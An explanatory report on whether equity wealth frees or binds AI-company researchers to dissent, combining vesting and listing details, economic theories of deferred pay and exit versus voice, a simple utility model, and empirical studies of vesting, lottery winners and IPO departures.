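# Does Wealth Free AI Researchers to Dissent, or Bind Them?

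## What AI researchers own, and the two claims about it

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, and the rapid rise in the companies' value has made many researchers millionaires. People disagree about how this wealth affects dissent, which here means objecting inside the company, criticising it in public, reporting it to an authority, or resigning in protest. Some say the money frees researchers to dissent because they no longer need the job. Others say it binds them because much of it depends on their staying and on the company's continued success.

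In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, resigned with a public warning. It reached 100 million people, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Associated Press, 2026). One side can point to the shares Coxon still held in OpenAI, his previous employer, and the other to the Anthropic shares that, he told Axios, he gave up by leaving two months too early to keep them (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

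### From offer letter to cash

A researcher's offer letter might include 48,000 shares that vest, or become hers to keep, over four years. At that rate, 1,000 shares vest for each month she works, though some companies count in quarters. The rest are unvested equity, which the company has promised her but which she loses if she leaves before it vests.

Many grants begin with a vesting cliff, an initial period of employment during which no shares vest. Under the traditional one-year cliff, our researcher would receive nothing for twelve months and then 12,000 shares at once, the first 25% of her package. Walker (2025) describes this standard arrangement in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. AI companies have been shortening the wait. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending it altogether, according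 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Anthropic still had a six-month cliff when Coxon left. If our researcher resigned after five months, she would keep 5,000 shares with no cliff, but none with a six-month cliff.

As a grant vests, she has fewer unvested shares to lose by leaving. Refresh grants, which are new awards of unvested shares to someone already employed, counteract this. Suppose she receives 16,000 more shares at the end of each of her first three years, each batch again vesting over four. When the original grant runs out at the end of year four, she has 72,000 vested shares and 24,000 still to come, half as many as the original grant contained. Another refresh at that point would raise the unvested number to 40,000. As long as the company keeps making these awards, she will lose some unvested shares whenever she leaves.

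What she holds also depends on the form of the award. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. If the share is worth $83 and the fixed price is $2.91, the holder gains about $80 a share by using the option. If the share falls below the fixed price, the option isn't worth using. Many American start-ups give people who leave only about ninety days to use their vested options. Someone who leaves with 48,000 vested options at $2.91 would need roughly $140,000 in that time to buy the shares, perhaps with a tax bill on top, and she may have no way to sell them.

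A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the holder a free share once certain conditions are met. The holder usually has to work for a set period, and sometimes the company must also list on a stock market.

OpenAI used to give its staff profit participation units, which were claims on part of the future profits of its commercial arm rather than shares in the company. Because OpenAI had no profits to distribute, the practical way for staff to turn units into money was to sell them to investors in sales that OpenAI organised. Ordinary shares replaced the units when the company reorganised in 2025.

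Anthropic staff may hold options, restricted stock units, shares or a mixture. Aspiriant, a wealth adviser, warns in *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026) that awards that look alike on paper can be taxed very differently. In the United States, a person who uses an option may owe tax on the gain straight away, even if she keeps the shares. Restricted stock units generally count as income when the shares arrive. Employees of a company that stays private for years can therefore owe tax on shares before they can sell any. Wilson (2026) discusses this problem in *AI liquidity*, an article for personnel managers.

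Liquidity is how easily shares can be turned into cash, and shares in a private company have little of it. Companies usually address this with a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell shares to investors or back to the company, on terms the company sets. In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, for example, only current and former staff with two years' service could take part, and they could sell at most 20% of their shares, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Under those limits, a researcher with $20 million in shares could sell no more than $2 million worth.

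A stock-market listing gives shareholders a much larger market, but insiders may not sell some or all of their shares during an initial period called the lock-up. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that when Anthropic listed in November 2026, its non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's annual results. They can sell the rest in stages over the following year. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day.

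If the imaginary researcher reached the end of her fourth year on that day, holding shares rather than options, her 72,000 vested shares would be worth about $6 million at the offer price of $83. She could sell a tenth of them, for about $600,000 before tax. By resigning, she would lose all 24,000 of her unvested shares, worth a further $2 million, so whether she is free depends on which of these sums one considers.

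### How much the staff of one company hold

Anthropic's listing produced the best public figures on this kind of wealth, although they cover all employees, not just researchers. The widely reported value of the employees' equity is $232 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) sets out the calculation. The prospectus, the document that describes a company to would-be investors, lists 1.774 billion shares under option and 1.027 billion restricted stock units. At $83 each, these 2.8 billion shares come to $232.5 billion. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so the mean is $43.9 million per employee.

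That mean is a poor guide to what anyone could spend. It is calculated before tax and before the $5.2 billion that option holders would have to pay for their shares. More important for the question of dissent, none of the restricted stock units, which make up about $85 billion (37%) of the total, had met their service condition on the day of the listing. The unvested portion is probably larger, because options also vest over time and some of those counted are likely to be recent. However, the calculation omits shares that staff already owned outright, for instance from using their options earlier.

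That omission also bears on whether the total includes Anthropic's seven founders, whose stakes Fore put at about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. Published accounts do not settle this. Founders ordinarily own their shares outright from the start, in which case a count of options and restricted stock units would miss most of their wealth. If the total did include the whole $139 billion, the mean for everyone else would fall to about $17.6 million. Fore's *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (2026) gives a different headline figure of $430 billion. That figure may include the founders, since their stakes and the staff awards together were worth roughly $435 billion at the first day's closing price.

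Even without the founders, the distribution is steeply skewed. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites outside estimates that nearly every employee holds at least $1 million, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. Another estimate puts that last group at 400 or more. These numbers come from models, since the prospectus gives totals but no breakdown by person. If they are roughly right, the median employee holds about $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. That is still enough to live on indefinitely, if the employee can sell it. A new hire with $2 million in unvested units is in a very different position from an early engineer with $100 million in old options, so a claim about "rich AI researchers" may be true of only one of them.

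The shares also bring little formal power over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain limited matters. A researcher who wants to change what Anthropic does cannot expect to outvote its leadership, so the shares must affect dissent mainly through money.

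### The freedom claim and the handcuffs claim

The strongest version of the freedom claim starts from the fact that most employees keep quiet because they need their pay. They have rent to cover, and they fear that if they lose their job, a reputation for making trouble will keep them from getting another one. A researcher with $10 million in cash has neither problem. At a 3% annual return, that sum yields $300,000 a year. Such a person can resign on principle, hire a lawyer, spend years out of work, or pay others to examine the company from outside. More pay also matters less to someone who already has plenty of money, which weakens the company's main means of persuasion.

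It is hard to find a prominent person who has argued exactly this about AI researchers. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, came close in December 2025 when she explained to staff why the company was ending its vesting cliff. According to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), she said the change would encourage new employees to take risks without fear of being dismissed before they had received any equity. Her reported remarks concern risk-taking at work in general, and OpenAI was also competing for recruits. But the same reasoning applies to dissent, because an employee who already has some shares has less to fear from annoying a manager.

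The handcuffs claim takes its name from "golden handcuffs", pay that employees lose if they leave. Its proponents can accept that cash makes people freer while denying that most researchers hold their wealth in cash. Much of the wealth is unvested, and refresh grants keep replenishing the unvested part. A rising share price increases the cost of resigning, so dissent may cost researchers the most just when a company is moving fastest. Vested shares also tie their owners to the company until the owners can sell them, because the shares' value depends on the company's reputation. Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and $88.30 on its second, which cut the value of the staff's awards by about $25 billion. Employees in a lock-up could not sell, and would have had little reason to add to the bad news. Some companies have also used exit agreements to put vested equity at risk.

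Coxon comes closest to being a named proponent of the claim that wealth binds researchers. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, implying that colleagues with shares do. Employers openly use equity to keep people, and Wilson treats retention as its ordinary purpose. That supports the part of the claim about leaving, but showing that people who stay for the money also stay silent would require separate evidence. Kanchwala notes in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from the company's safety mission. That concern is about motivation more than what staff would lose by speaking.

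The two claims are largely about different kinds of wealth, so they conflict less than they appear to. The claim that wealth frees researchers to dissent rests on cash and shares they can sell, while the claim that it binds them rests on unvested and locked shares. Most researchers at a successful company have some of each. The disagreement is over which kind influences their decisions more, and the answer may depend on the action they are considering.

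### What a researcher might do

Researchers who object inside the company lose no shares unless they are dismissed or given a smaller refresh grant as a result. Savings make those risks easier to bear. Unvested equity could even lead a worried researcher who cannot afford to leave to argue internally instead, though it could just as well lead them to stay quiet.

Criticizing a company publicly is riskier while still employed there. The critic could lose the job and any unvested equity, and may lower the value of colleagues' shares. Even so, after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

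A quiet exit, meaning one without a stated reason, is not dissent in the sense used here, but it belongs in the comparison because a troubled researcher may choose it instead. Vested wealth makes a quiet exit easy, perhaps too easy, since someone who can afford to retire can leave rather than fight. A researcher who criticizes the company publicly on leaving forfeits the same unvested shares as one who leaves quietly, but also risks a legal dispute and, if they still hold stock, a fall in its price. Wealth could therefore lead more researchers to leave without leading more of them to give warnings.

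A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public. Those who report to an authority can sometimes do so in confidence and keep their jobs, in which case their shares continue to vest. Money helps with legal advice, but a whistleblower with a large unvested holding has more to lose if the employer discovers who made the report.

Finally, a researcher can pay for work outside the company, such as independent safety testing or journalism. This too falls outside the definition of dissent, though it may give dissenters somewhere to go. Only money the researcher can spend or give away helps here, and the surest way to have more of it is to stay until the shares vest and the lock-up ends. A researcher who stays in order to donate more later may say nothing in the meantime.

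## Theory: what dissent costs at different stages of wealth

Employers deferred part of workers' pay long before AI companies began granting shares, and economists have several theories about why. They developed these theories to explain effort and staff turnover rather than dissent, but the theories also show what a researcher stands to lose by resigning or speaking out, which makes it possible to estimate how that loss changes as she grows richer.

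### Pay that employees must wait for

The economist Edward Lazear gave a standard account of deferred pay in papers of 1979 and 1981 and restated it in *Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility* (1982). A firm pays a worker less than she produces early in her career and more than she produces later. Over her whole career she earns as much as if her pay had always matched her output, but if she loses the job midway, she never collects the later excess. The economist Kevin Lang describes the low early wages as a kind of bond, which the firm returns through higher pay later and which a worker forfeits if she is caught shirking and fired. Balan, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, notes that the theory applies where employers find it costly to monitor their staff. An employer who can check only occasionally needs a heavy penalty to deter shirking.

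Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year for her firm throughout her career, and the firm pays her $80,000 a year in the first half and $120,000 in the second. Ten years before she retires, another firm offers her $110,000 a year, which is what she would produce there. She stays, even though she would produce more at the new firm, because moving would cost her $10,000 a year. Lazear's remedy is severance pay. Her present firm pays her $20,000 a year more than she produces, so it could give her that sum for each remaining year if she left and be no worse off. She would leave, because the severance and her new salary would total $130,000 a year. Lazear examined 244 of the largest American pension plans and concluded that many acted as severance pay, since people who retired early received pensions worth more in total.

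An AI researcher with unvested shares is like the worker with no severance pay, who may stay in a job she would rather leave. In Lazear's model, however, the worker has little to lose at first, and the sum at stake grows over the years she is underpaid. With a share grant, the whole award is at stake on the first day.

In Lazear's model, the firm dismisses people for doing too little work. Extending the model to dissent requires an assumption he did not make, because the threat of dismissal deters criticism only if staff believe the company would also dismiss a critic or pass her over for new shares. Lazear did note that a firm sometimes wants a worker to resign and may make her working conditions miserable so that she does. An internal critic could face similar pressure, since her resignation would return her unvested shares to the company without the publicity of a dismissal.

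Lazear's discussion of vesting comes closest to the situation of rich AI researchers. Once a pension has vested, the worker keeps it however she behaves, so the firm can no longer threaten to take it away. Lazear listed several ways a firm might respond if the law required vesting. It could defer pay through steeper wage rises instead. It could tie the pension to final salary and withhold the last few raises from people who slacked. It could even break the law and refuse to pay some pensions, and the pension would still reward effort as long as the firm cheated hard workers less often than others.

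Two of these responses have close parallels in share contracts. A company whose researchers have vested can offer them a refresh grant of new shares or threaten to claw back shares they have already earned. Lazear thought "vesting" was not especially meaningful when the employer could rewrite the benefit formula, and the same doubt applies to vested shares that a company can cancel.

### Shares that rise with outside offers

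Lazear's theory explains why a firm would defer pay, but not why it would do so in shares. Shares are an odd way to reward ordinary employees, who bear the risk of a falling price and can do little to raise it. Chang (2001), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a new graduate at a multibillion-dollar company who creates $1 million of value for shareholders but whose own options might gain less than a dollar.

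In *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, Oyer (2002; final version 2004) proposed that companies give employees shares to retain them. When an industry booms, rival firms raise their offers. A company that paid only salaries would have to renegotiate with its staff or replace those who left, and both are expensive. If employees already hold shares in the company, the boom raises the value of those shares too, so they have less reason to leave. In a slump the shares lose value, but the company can still expect to keep its staff because outside offers also shrink.

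This works only if employees give something up by leaving. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) explains that employees who leave forfeit their unvested options, which are worth most when the industry is doing well and other employers are most eager to hire. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) also note that any deferred pay makes leaving costly, and that shares have the added advantage of rising and falling in value with employees' outside opportunities. They calculated that options could be cheaper than constantly adjusting salaries if the going rate for a middle manager moved by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years. For AI researchers, both the awards and the rival offers can be worth millions.

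Oyer's theory implies that unvested shares may bind researchers less than the handcuffs claim suggests. If outside offers rise with the share price, a researcher with $3 million in unvested shares may be able to get a similar award from a rival. She would then give up much less than $3 million by leaving, as long as she leaves quietly. If she leaves with a public warning about the whole industry, it may be that no rival will hire her, and she would lose the full amount. Shares could therefore do little to stop people moving between AI companies while still discouraging them from resigning in protest.

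Oyer and Schaefer raise another possibility, that options attract optimists. They estimate that a somewhat cautious employee who expected the stock to rise by about 25% a year would prefer a typical package of salary and options to cash alone that cost the employer the same. If AI companies also attract optimists, their staff may value unvested shares at more than the current price. An outsider who valued the shares at the current price would then underestimate what staff think they are giving up.

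Oyer limited the argument to large companies because, he told Chang, options at a startup are strong incentives to work hard. An employee at a ten-person company can visibly affect what it is worth, and also has more reason to worry that a public warning would destroy the value of the shares.

### Leaving and complaining

Neither theory explains how an unhappy employee chooses between resigning and trying to change the company. The economist Albert Hirschman took up that choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where he called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice" and asked when people use each. One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly for years despite competition from trucks. Hirschman argued that the competition let the most dissatisfied customers, who would otherwise have complained loudest, switch to trucks. The railway could manage without them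 because it had public money to fall back on.

Hirschman argues that people generally complain more when leaving is hard, including when loyalty makes them reluctant to go. But their complaints carry more weight when they could plausibly leave.

For AI researchers, this means wealth could have opposite effects on the same person. A researcher with plenty of cash can tell her managers that she will resign unless they delay a release, and they have reason to believe her. She can also simply leave, as the railway's customers did. A colleague with $20 million in unvested shares has more reason to stay and argue, but her managers have less reason to believe she would resign, because they know how much she would lose.

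Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit and voice as a bargaining problem. Exit is costly for the member, and the organisation's leaders may be able to prevent it by choosing a different policy. Preventing it creates a gain, and voice, though also costly, gives members a share of that gain. This implies that a researcher has most influence when the company badly wants to keep her and she can afford to leave. If she would never resign because she would lose her unvested shares, her managers have no exit to prevent, so there is no gain to bargain over.

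Hirschman's customers, such as railway passengers, can usually complain without being expelled, but a company can dismiss an employee who criticizes it. She then loses her unvested shares, just as if she had resigned. An employee with unvested shares therefore risks losing money by complaining as well as by leaving, although her expected loss from complaining is smaller as long as dismissal is uncertain.

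### A formula for the cost of quitting and speaking

In a simple model, a researcher has L in cash, V in vested shares that she cannot yet sell, and U in unvested shares, all in millions of dollars. If she resigns, she loses U. If she also criticises the company, she loses V with probability p, for instance because the company cancels those shares.

The model also needs an assumption about what money is worth to her. A common choice is the natural logarithm of wealth, written ln, under which every doubling matters equally: going from $1 million to $2 million is as good as going from $10 million to $20 million. The cost of quitting and speaking is then the value of everything she has now, minus the average value of what she might be left with:

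cost = ln(L + V + U) − [(1 − p) ln(L + V) + p ln(L)]

A cost of 0.69 is as bad as losing half of one's wealth for certain. She will speak if speaking matters to her more than the cost. People differ widely in how much it matters, so the formula alone does not determine whether she will speak.

Rearranging the terms separates the price of leaving from the price of speaking:

cost = ln[(L + V + U) / (L + V)] + p ln[(L + V) / L]

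The first part is what she loses by resigning, even if she says nothing, and the second is what she loses if she criticises the company afterwards.

Suppose she starts with $200,000 in cash, $2 million in vested shares she cannot sell and $3 million in unvested shares, and believes there is an even chance of losing the vested shares if she speaks. The cost is about 2.06. That is as bad as a certain fall in her wealth from $5.2 million to about $660,000, or roughly three halvings. Then a tender offer lets her sell all her vested shares, and the cost drops to 0.86. Finally, the company gives her a refresh grant that lifts her unvested shares to $20 million, and the cost climbs to 2.31, which is higher than before the sale. (These sums ignore tax.)

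| Stage | Cash, vested and unvested ($ million) | Cost of leaving quietly | Added cost of speaking | Total cost | Expected loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 0.2, 2 and 3 | 0.86 | 1.20 | 2.06 | $4 million |
| After the sale | 2.2, 0 and 3 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 | $3 million |
| After the new grant | 2.2, 0 and 20 | 2.31 | 0 | 2.31 | $20 million |

Selling her shares removes the financial cost of speaking out but doesn't change what she would lose by resigning. The grant increases that loss, though it adds nothing to the cost of speaking out after she leaves. A sharp rise in the share price would have the same effect as the grant. If her $3 million in unvested shares rose nearly sevenfold after the sale, she would forfeit about $20 million by resigning, even without receiving any new shares.

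If she quits, she leaves with $2.2 million with or without the grant, and can pay her rent and her lawyer equally well. The grant only increases how much she could have by staying. It took away none of her freedom if freedom means being able to live without the job, but most of it if freedom means losing little money by leaving. The two sides of the argument about rich researchers often use these different definitions of freedom.

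The chance p is her own estimate of how likely the company is to cancel her vested shares, so a threat can deter her even if the company never carries it out. Before the sale, a 10% chance of losing the shares adds 0.24 to the cost, and a certain loss adds 2.40. A credible promise never to cancel anyone's shares would reduce the total from 2.06 to 0.86, the same reduction as the sale, without the company paying her anything.

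The same figures can be used to estimate roughly what dissent costs someone who stays. If she reports the company to a regulator, and the company would dismiss her only if it found out, the expected cost of the report is the total in the table multiplied by the chance of discovery. With a 10% chance, that is about 0.23 after the new grant, compared with 2.31 for resigning and speaking.

### How quickly extra money loses its value

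In dollars, the expected loss from dissent is $4 million before the sale, $3 million after it and $20 million after the new grant. The sale reduces the cost by only a quarter, compared with more than half on the logarithmic measure. The dollar measure counts an even chance of losing $2 million as a $1 million loss, even though losing would leave her with only $200,000. The new grant makes dissent five times as expensive as it was before the sale, whereas the logarithmic measure put the cost only slightly higher.

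The choice between plain dollars and the logarithm matters even more when comparing people of different wealth. If a researcher had ten times as much of everything, dissent would cost ten times as much in plain dollars. With the logarithm, the loss would stay the same, because it depends only on the proportions between cash, vested shares and unvested shares. So neither version allows for the central idea of the freedom claim, that being rich makes dissent easier.

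That result requires extra money to lose its value faster than it does under the logarithm. For example, the value of wealth might be minus one divided by the number of millions. The cost is then 2.53 before the sale, 0.26 after it and 0.41 after the new grant, and making her ten times richer cuts each figure to a tenth. These figures can't be compared with the logarithmic ones. Under this assumption, selling her shares frees her almost completely, and even a grant of millions barely binds her.

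Under all three assumptions, the sale lowers the cost of dissent and the grant raises it, but which effect is bigger differs from one assumption to another. Theory cannot settle which is bigger because the answer depends on how much researchers care about a tenth or twentieth million.

### What the formula omits

Some people have "enough" at a certain level of wealth, and more money has no value to them. Suppose the researcher values wealth logarithmically up to that level. If it is $2 million, she loses nothing she values by quitting and speaking after the sale, however large a refresh grant she gives up. If it is $10 million, the new grant still raises her loss from 0.86 to 1.51. Even someone who wants only $2 million is vulnerable before the sale, when speaking could leave her with a tenth of that amount.

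The formula treats vested shares like cash unless the company cancels them. But she cannot pay rent with them, and they may lose value before she can sell. For someone with $200,000 in cash and no salary, selling shares probably makes it easier to resign as well as to speak out.

Future pay could raise or lower the cost. Suppose that after the new grant a rival would give her $10 million in shares if she left quietly, but nothing if she criticised the industry. Leaving quietly would then cost 0.60 instead of 2.31, and speaking would add 1.71. Most of her cost would come from speaking even if she had sold every vested share and had no fear of a clawback. The formula also counts her unvested shares as if she already had them, though she would have to work for years to receive them all.

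Legal costs are hardest on people with little cash. Before the sale, a $150,000 bill could leave her with only $50,000 and would raise the total from 2.06 to 2.79. After the sale, the same bill would raise the total only from 0.86 to 0.93. This is one of the clearer ways that having money to spend makes dissent easier.

Finally, a researcher who still owns shares in her company loses money if her dissent lowers their price. At a very large company, this direct loss is usually small. If she owns $2 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, a warning that destroyed $1 million of the company's value would cost her $2, by the arithmetic in Chang's example. The warning would have to destroy $50 billion to cost her $100,000. Her colleagues together would lose far more, so any pressure to protect the share price is more likely to come from them than from her own holding.

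### Predictions

If unvested shares keep people from quitting, resignations should be rare just before a vesting date and more common just after it, and a refresh grant should reduce them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, but one case cannot show how common such exceptions are. Selling vested shares should affect resignations less, because in the formula it does not change the price of quitting. If many researchers quit after a tender offer, that would suggest they do not regard locked shares as equivalent to cash.

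The effect of threats to vested shares is easier to isolate among former employees, because they have no unvested shares left to lose. If a company stops threatening to cancel their vested shares, or lets them sell, more of them should speak publicly, even if no more current employees resign.

Current staff with large unvested holdings are likely to choose kinds of dissent that put less of those holdings at risk, so they are likely to object internally or report to an authority in confidence more often than they resign in protest. If colleagues with less to lose object just as rarely, unvested shares probably don't explain why staff with large holdings stay quiet.

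Comparing early employees with recent recruits would help show how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose an early employee has $100 million in cash and $5 million in unvested shares, while a recruit has $200,000 in cash and $2 million in unvested shares. The early employee would lose more dollars by resigning, but measured by the logarithm of wealth, her loss is 0.05 and the recruit's is 2.40. If early employees who have sold their shares speak out much more often than recent recruits, that would favour the freedom claim, although the two groups may also differ in age, seniority and loyalty to the company. If early employees are just as silent after selling, when they have nothing left to vest and face no threat, something other than the risk of losing shares must be keeping them quiet.

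## Field studies of unvested pay, windfalls and quitting

If unvested shares keep people in their jobs, resignations should rise just after vesting dates. Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, using records of individual employees who held options. The vesting dates were partly random, so a jump in resignations straight afterwards would probably be caused by the vesting itself. Option holders' quitting rate rose by between 88% and 239% shortly after vesting. If 1% of them would normally quit in a given month, an increase of that size would mean that between 1.9% and 3.4% quit.

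The increase appeared only among people who left voluntarily, and it was larger when their options were worth more. Both details suggest that the money had kept them in their jobs, though Gong and colleagues estimate that employees delayed leaving by only three to five months.

In *The Option to Quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) found a longer delay in a study of staff turnover at companies that had made large option grants to employees in general. The options typically vested over three years, during which annual turnover was lower by about 2% of the workforce. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half of whom receive options, and a fifth of its staff normally leave each year. Of the 500 option holders, 100 would ordinarily leave each year, but only 80 do while their options are unvested. After three years, 60 people who would have left are still there. In the fourth year, when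 the options have probably vested, about 52 of those 60 leave.

Aldatmaz and colleagues found that turnover fell after companies granted options, but only when the stock market had done well since the grant. After a poor market, the unvested options were worth little and staff left at the usual rate. This is evidence against the explanation that companies granting options are simply better places to work, because turnover should then have fallen however the market performed. In the published abstract, they conclude that such plans "delay, instead of prevent, turnover".

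Some companies in the study made more than one large grant, and the later grants may have reduced departures after the first had vested. Refresh grants at AI companies could extend the delay in departures in the same way.

Employers seem to expect options to work this way. Oyer and Schaefer compared the options companies gave middle managers with what different theories would predict. The grants were consistent with trying to retain staff or attract optimists, but not with trying to make people work harder. This is evidence about employers' motives, though, and a company could be wrong about what keeps its staff.

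### When companies removed the wait

Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied what happened when American companies suddenly let their executives' options vest early. An accounting rule adopted in December 2004 required companies to count stock options as an expense, including options already granted but not yet vested. A company could avoid the charge on those earlier options by vesting them before the rule took effect, and 723 did. Their chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner on average. A chief executive who left could keep an extra $0.8 million in options, about as much as a year's equity pay.

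These companies might have differed from others in ways that also made executives leave. For example, some boards might have vested options early as a parting gift to a chief executive who was already going. To get around this problem, Jochem and colleagues compared companies whose financial years ended at different times. Companies whose year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. The companies had chosen these calendars long before anyone proposed the rule. Departures had been similar in both groups, but then rose among companies that vested options in 2005 and, a year later, among those that did so in 2006.

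Jochem and colleagues estimate that a fairly large increase in early vesting (one standard deviation) raised voluntary departures by chief executives from 5% to 21.2% a year. Among a wider group of top executives, departures rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. The effect was stronger for chief executives who would otherwise have waited longer for their options and for those whose options were worth more.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a 2015 draft of the same paper, Jochem and colleagues reported that a simple comparison between companies gave a much smaller increase, from 5.7% to 7.4%, while the method based on accounting calendars gave 18.8%. The larger figure applies to companies that vested options because of the deadline and may not hold for others. Still, chief executives' departures more than doubled within a year of early vesting.

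Retirements and dismissals do not explain the increase well, because it also appeared among chief executives under 55 and at the most profitable companies. Outside directors, who held little unvested equity, might also have become more likely to leave if the companies had been in trouble, but they did not.

Earlier studies had found no link between executives' unvested equity and their departures. The 2015 draft suggests two reasons. Boards may impose longer vesting periods when rivals are trying to hire their executives, which would hide the effect of vesting on departures. Executives who don't much mind losing shares may also choose companies with long vesting periods. Comparing AI companies by vesting period would present the same difficulty, since researchers who expect to leave early have reason to pick a company with a shorter one.

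Some executives wait for their shares to vest before they leave. Angela Ahrendts, then chief executive of the fashion company Burberry, announced in 2013 that she was leaving to run Apple's shops. She stayed at Burberry for almost a year, until a share grant worth £8 million had vested.

### Lottery winners

An executive whose options vest early can leave without losing them. She can often sell them too, and the cash may make her less dependent on a salary. The study of early vesting cannot separate these two effects. Lottery prizes come closer to isolating the effect of wealth, because winners keep the money whether or not they stay in their jobs.

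As the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute points out, prizes also have the advantage of changing one person's wealth without changing the whole economy. AI researchers tend to get rich during a boom, when rival employers are also making better offers. If one of them resigns, it is hard to tell whether the wealth or a better offer led to the decision.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied Swedish lottery players, among whom chance decided who won. Winning reduced earnings modestly. The drop came immediately, lasted for years, and was similar across sexes, ages and education levels. Using a model fitted to these results, the researchers calculate that each extra dollar would reduce lifetime earnings by 17 cents for a 20-year-old and by 4 cents for a 60-year-old, who has fewer working years left.

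American winners responded more strongly. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) followed winners' households through administrative records before and after the prize. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a given period, households earned about 50 cents less from work and spent about 60 cents more, while their taxes on earnings fell by 10 cents. Higher-income households cut their earnings by more.

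Suppose a researcher has $10 million in cash, which brings in $300,000 a year. If her household earns 50 cents less from work for each dollar of that income, its earnings fall by $150,000 a year. That is a 30% cut if she is the only earner and has a salary of $500,000. The Swedish model implies that she would give up between $400,000 and $1.7 million in earnings over the rest of her life, depending on her age, or roughly ten months' to three and a half years' salary. Few lottery prizes are close to $10 million, so these estimates extrapolate far beyond most of the evidence. Even so, neither study suggests that most people stop working as soon as they can afford to.

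We also can't tell from a fall in earnings how many people resigned. In a 2013 draft based on about 2.5 million Swedish lottery players, Cesarini and colleagues found that some winners stopped working and others kept working but earned less. If AI researchers' earnings fell by an average of 30%, it could mean that three in ten retired, or that everyone worked a shorter week.

The same draft found no sign that large prizes had disproportionate effects. This could still fit the idea that people work until they have "enough" and then lose interest in money. One might expect a sudden drop in earnings at that point, but people may differ in how much is enough. If one winner stops working at $500,000 and another at $5 million, average earnings will fall gradually as prizes get larger, even though each person stops abruptly.

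### Departures after a stock-market listing

A listing is something like a lottery win for staff with vested shares, because they can sell once any lock-up ends. But companies that list are usually doing well, so their staff may have better prospects than staff elsewhere. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, therefore compared companies that completed a listing with companies that applied for one and then withdrew. Whether a company went ahead depended partly on how the NASDAQ stock market moved while the company was looking for buyers, and those movements had little to do with the company itself.

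Bernstein studied patent records from nearly 2,000 companies and found that going public led to an "exodus of skilled inventors" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013). Dworin, summarizing the research, reports that inventors were roughly 18% more likely to leave after their company went public, and more likely to start new ventures. The inventors who stayed became less productive. Inventors at technology companies are probably the people in these studies who are most like AI researchers.

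Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, made the same kind of comparison for employees in general. They studied 3,400 American companies that applied to list between 1992 and early 2006, 77% of which completed the listing. On average, 2.3% of a company's employees left within three years for one of the five best-paid jobs at a start-up (a company no more than three years old). Completing a listing raised that share by 5.3 percentage points. The increase came mainly from younger and better-paid employees and was larger at high-tech companies. Departures to established companies did not change.

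Joining a start-up is riskier than moving to an established employer, so one would expect this pattern if wealth made people bolder. In a 2017 version of their paper, Babina and colleagues leaned towards that explanation, arguing that employees with share grants had become wealthier and could better tolerate the risk of a start-up, or could raise money for one. Another early version added that staff might have disliked how the company's culture changed after listing. By 2020 they had settled on a different explanation, in which managers of listed companies favour safer projects with quicker returns, and employees who like to experiment go elsewhere.

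The results do not clearly favour either explanation. Well-paid staff at high-tech companies probably hold the most shares, but they probably also do the most experimental work. The concentration among younger employees fits the 2020 account better if older staff held more shares, but younger people may also be more willing to take a risk once they have some savings. A better test would compare colleagues at the same company with large and small shareholdings.

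If wealth caused the departures, then letting AI researchers sell their shares should make them more willing to take risks, possibly including the risk of speaking out. But we can learn little about the effects of wealth from these departures if cautious management caused them.

Most people stayed in either case. Even with the increase, fewer than one in ten employees left for a leading job at a start-up. Babina and colleagues counted departures over three years, long enough for lock-ups to expire, so a count taken a few months after a listing could miss many departures.

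### How closely these people resemble AI researchers

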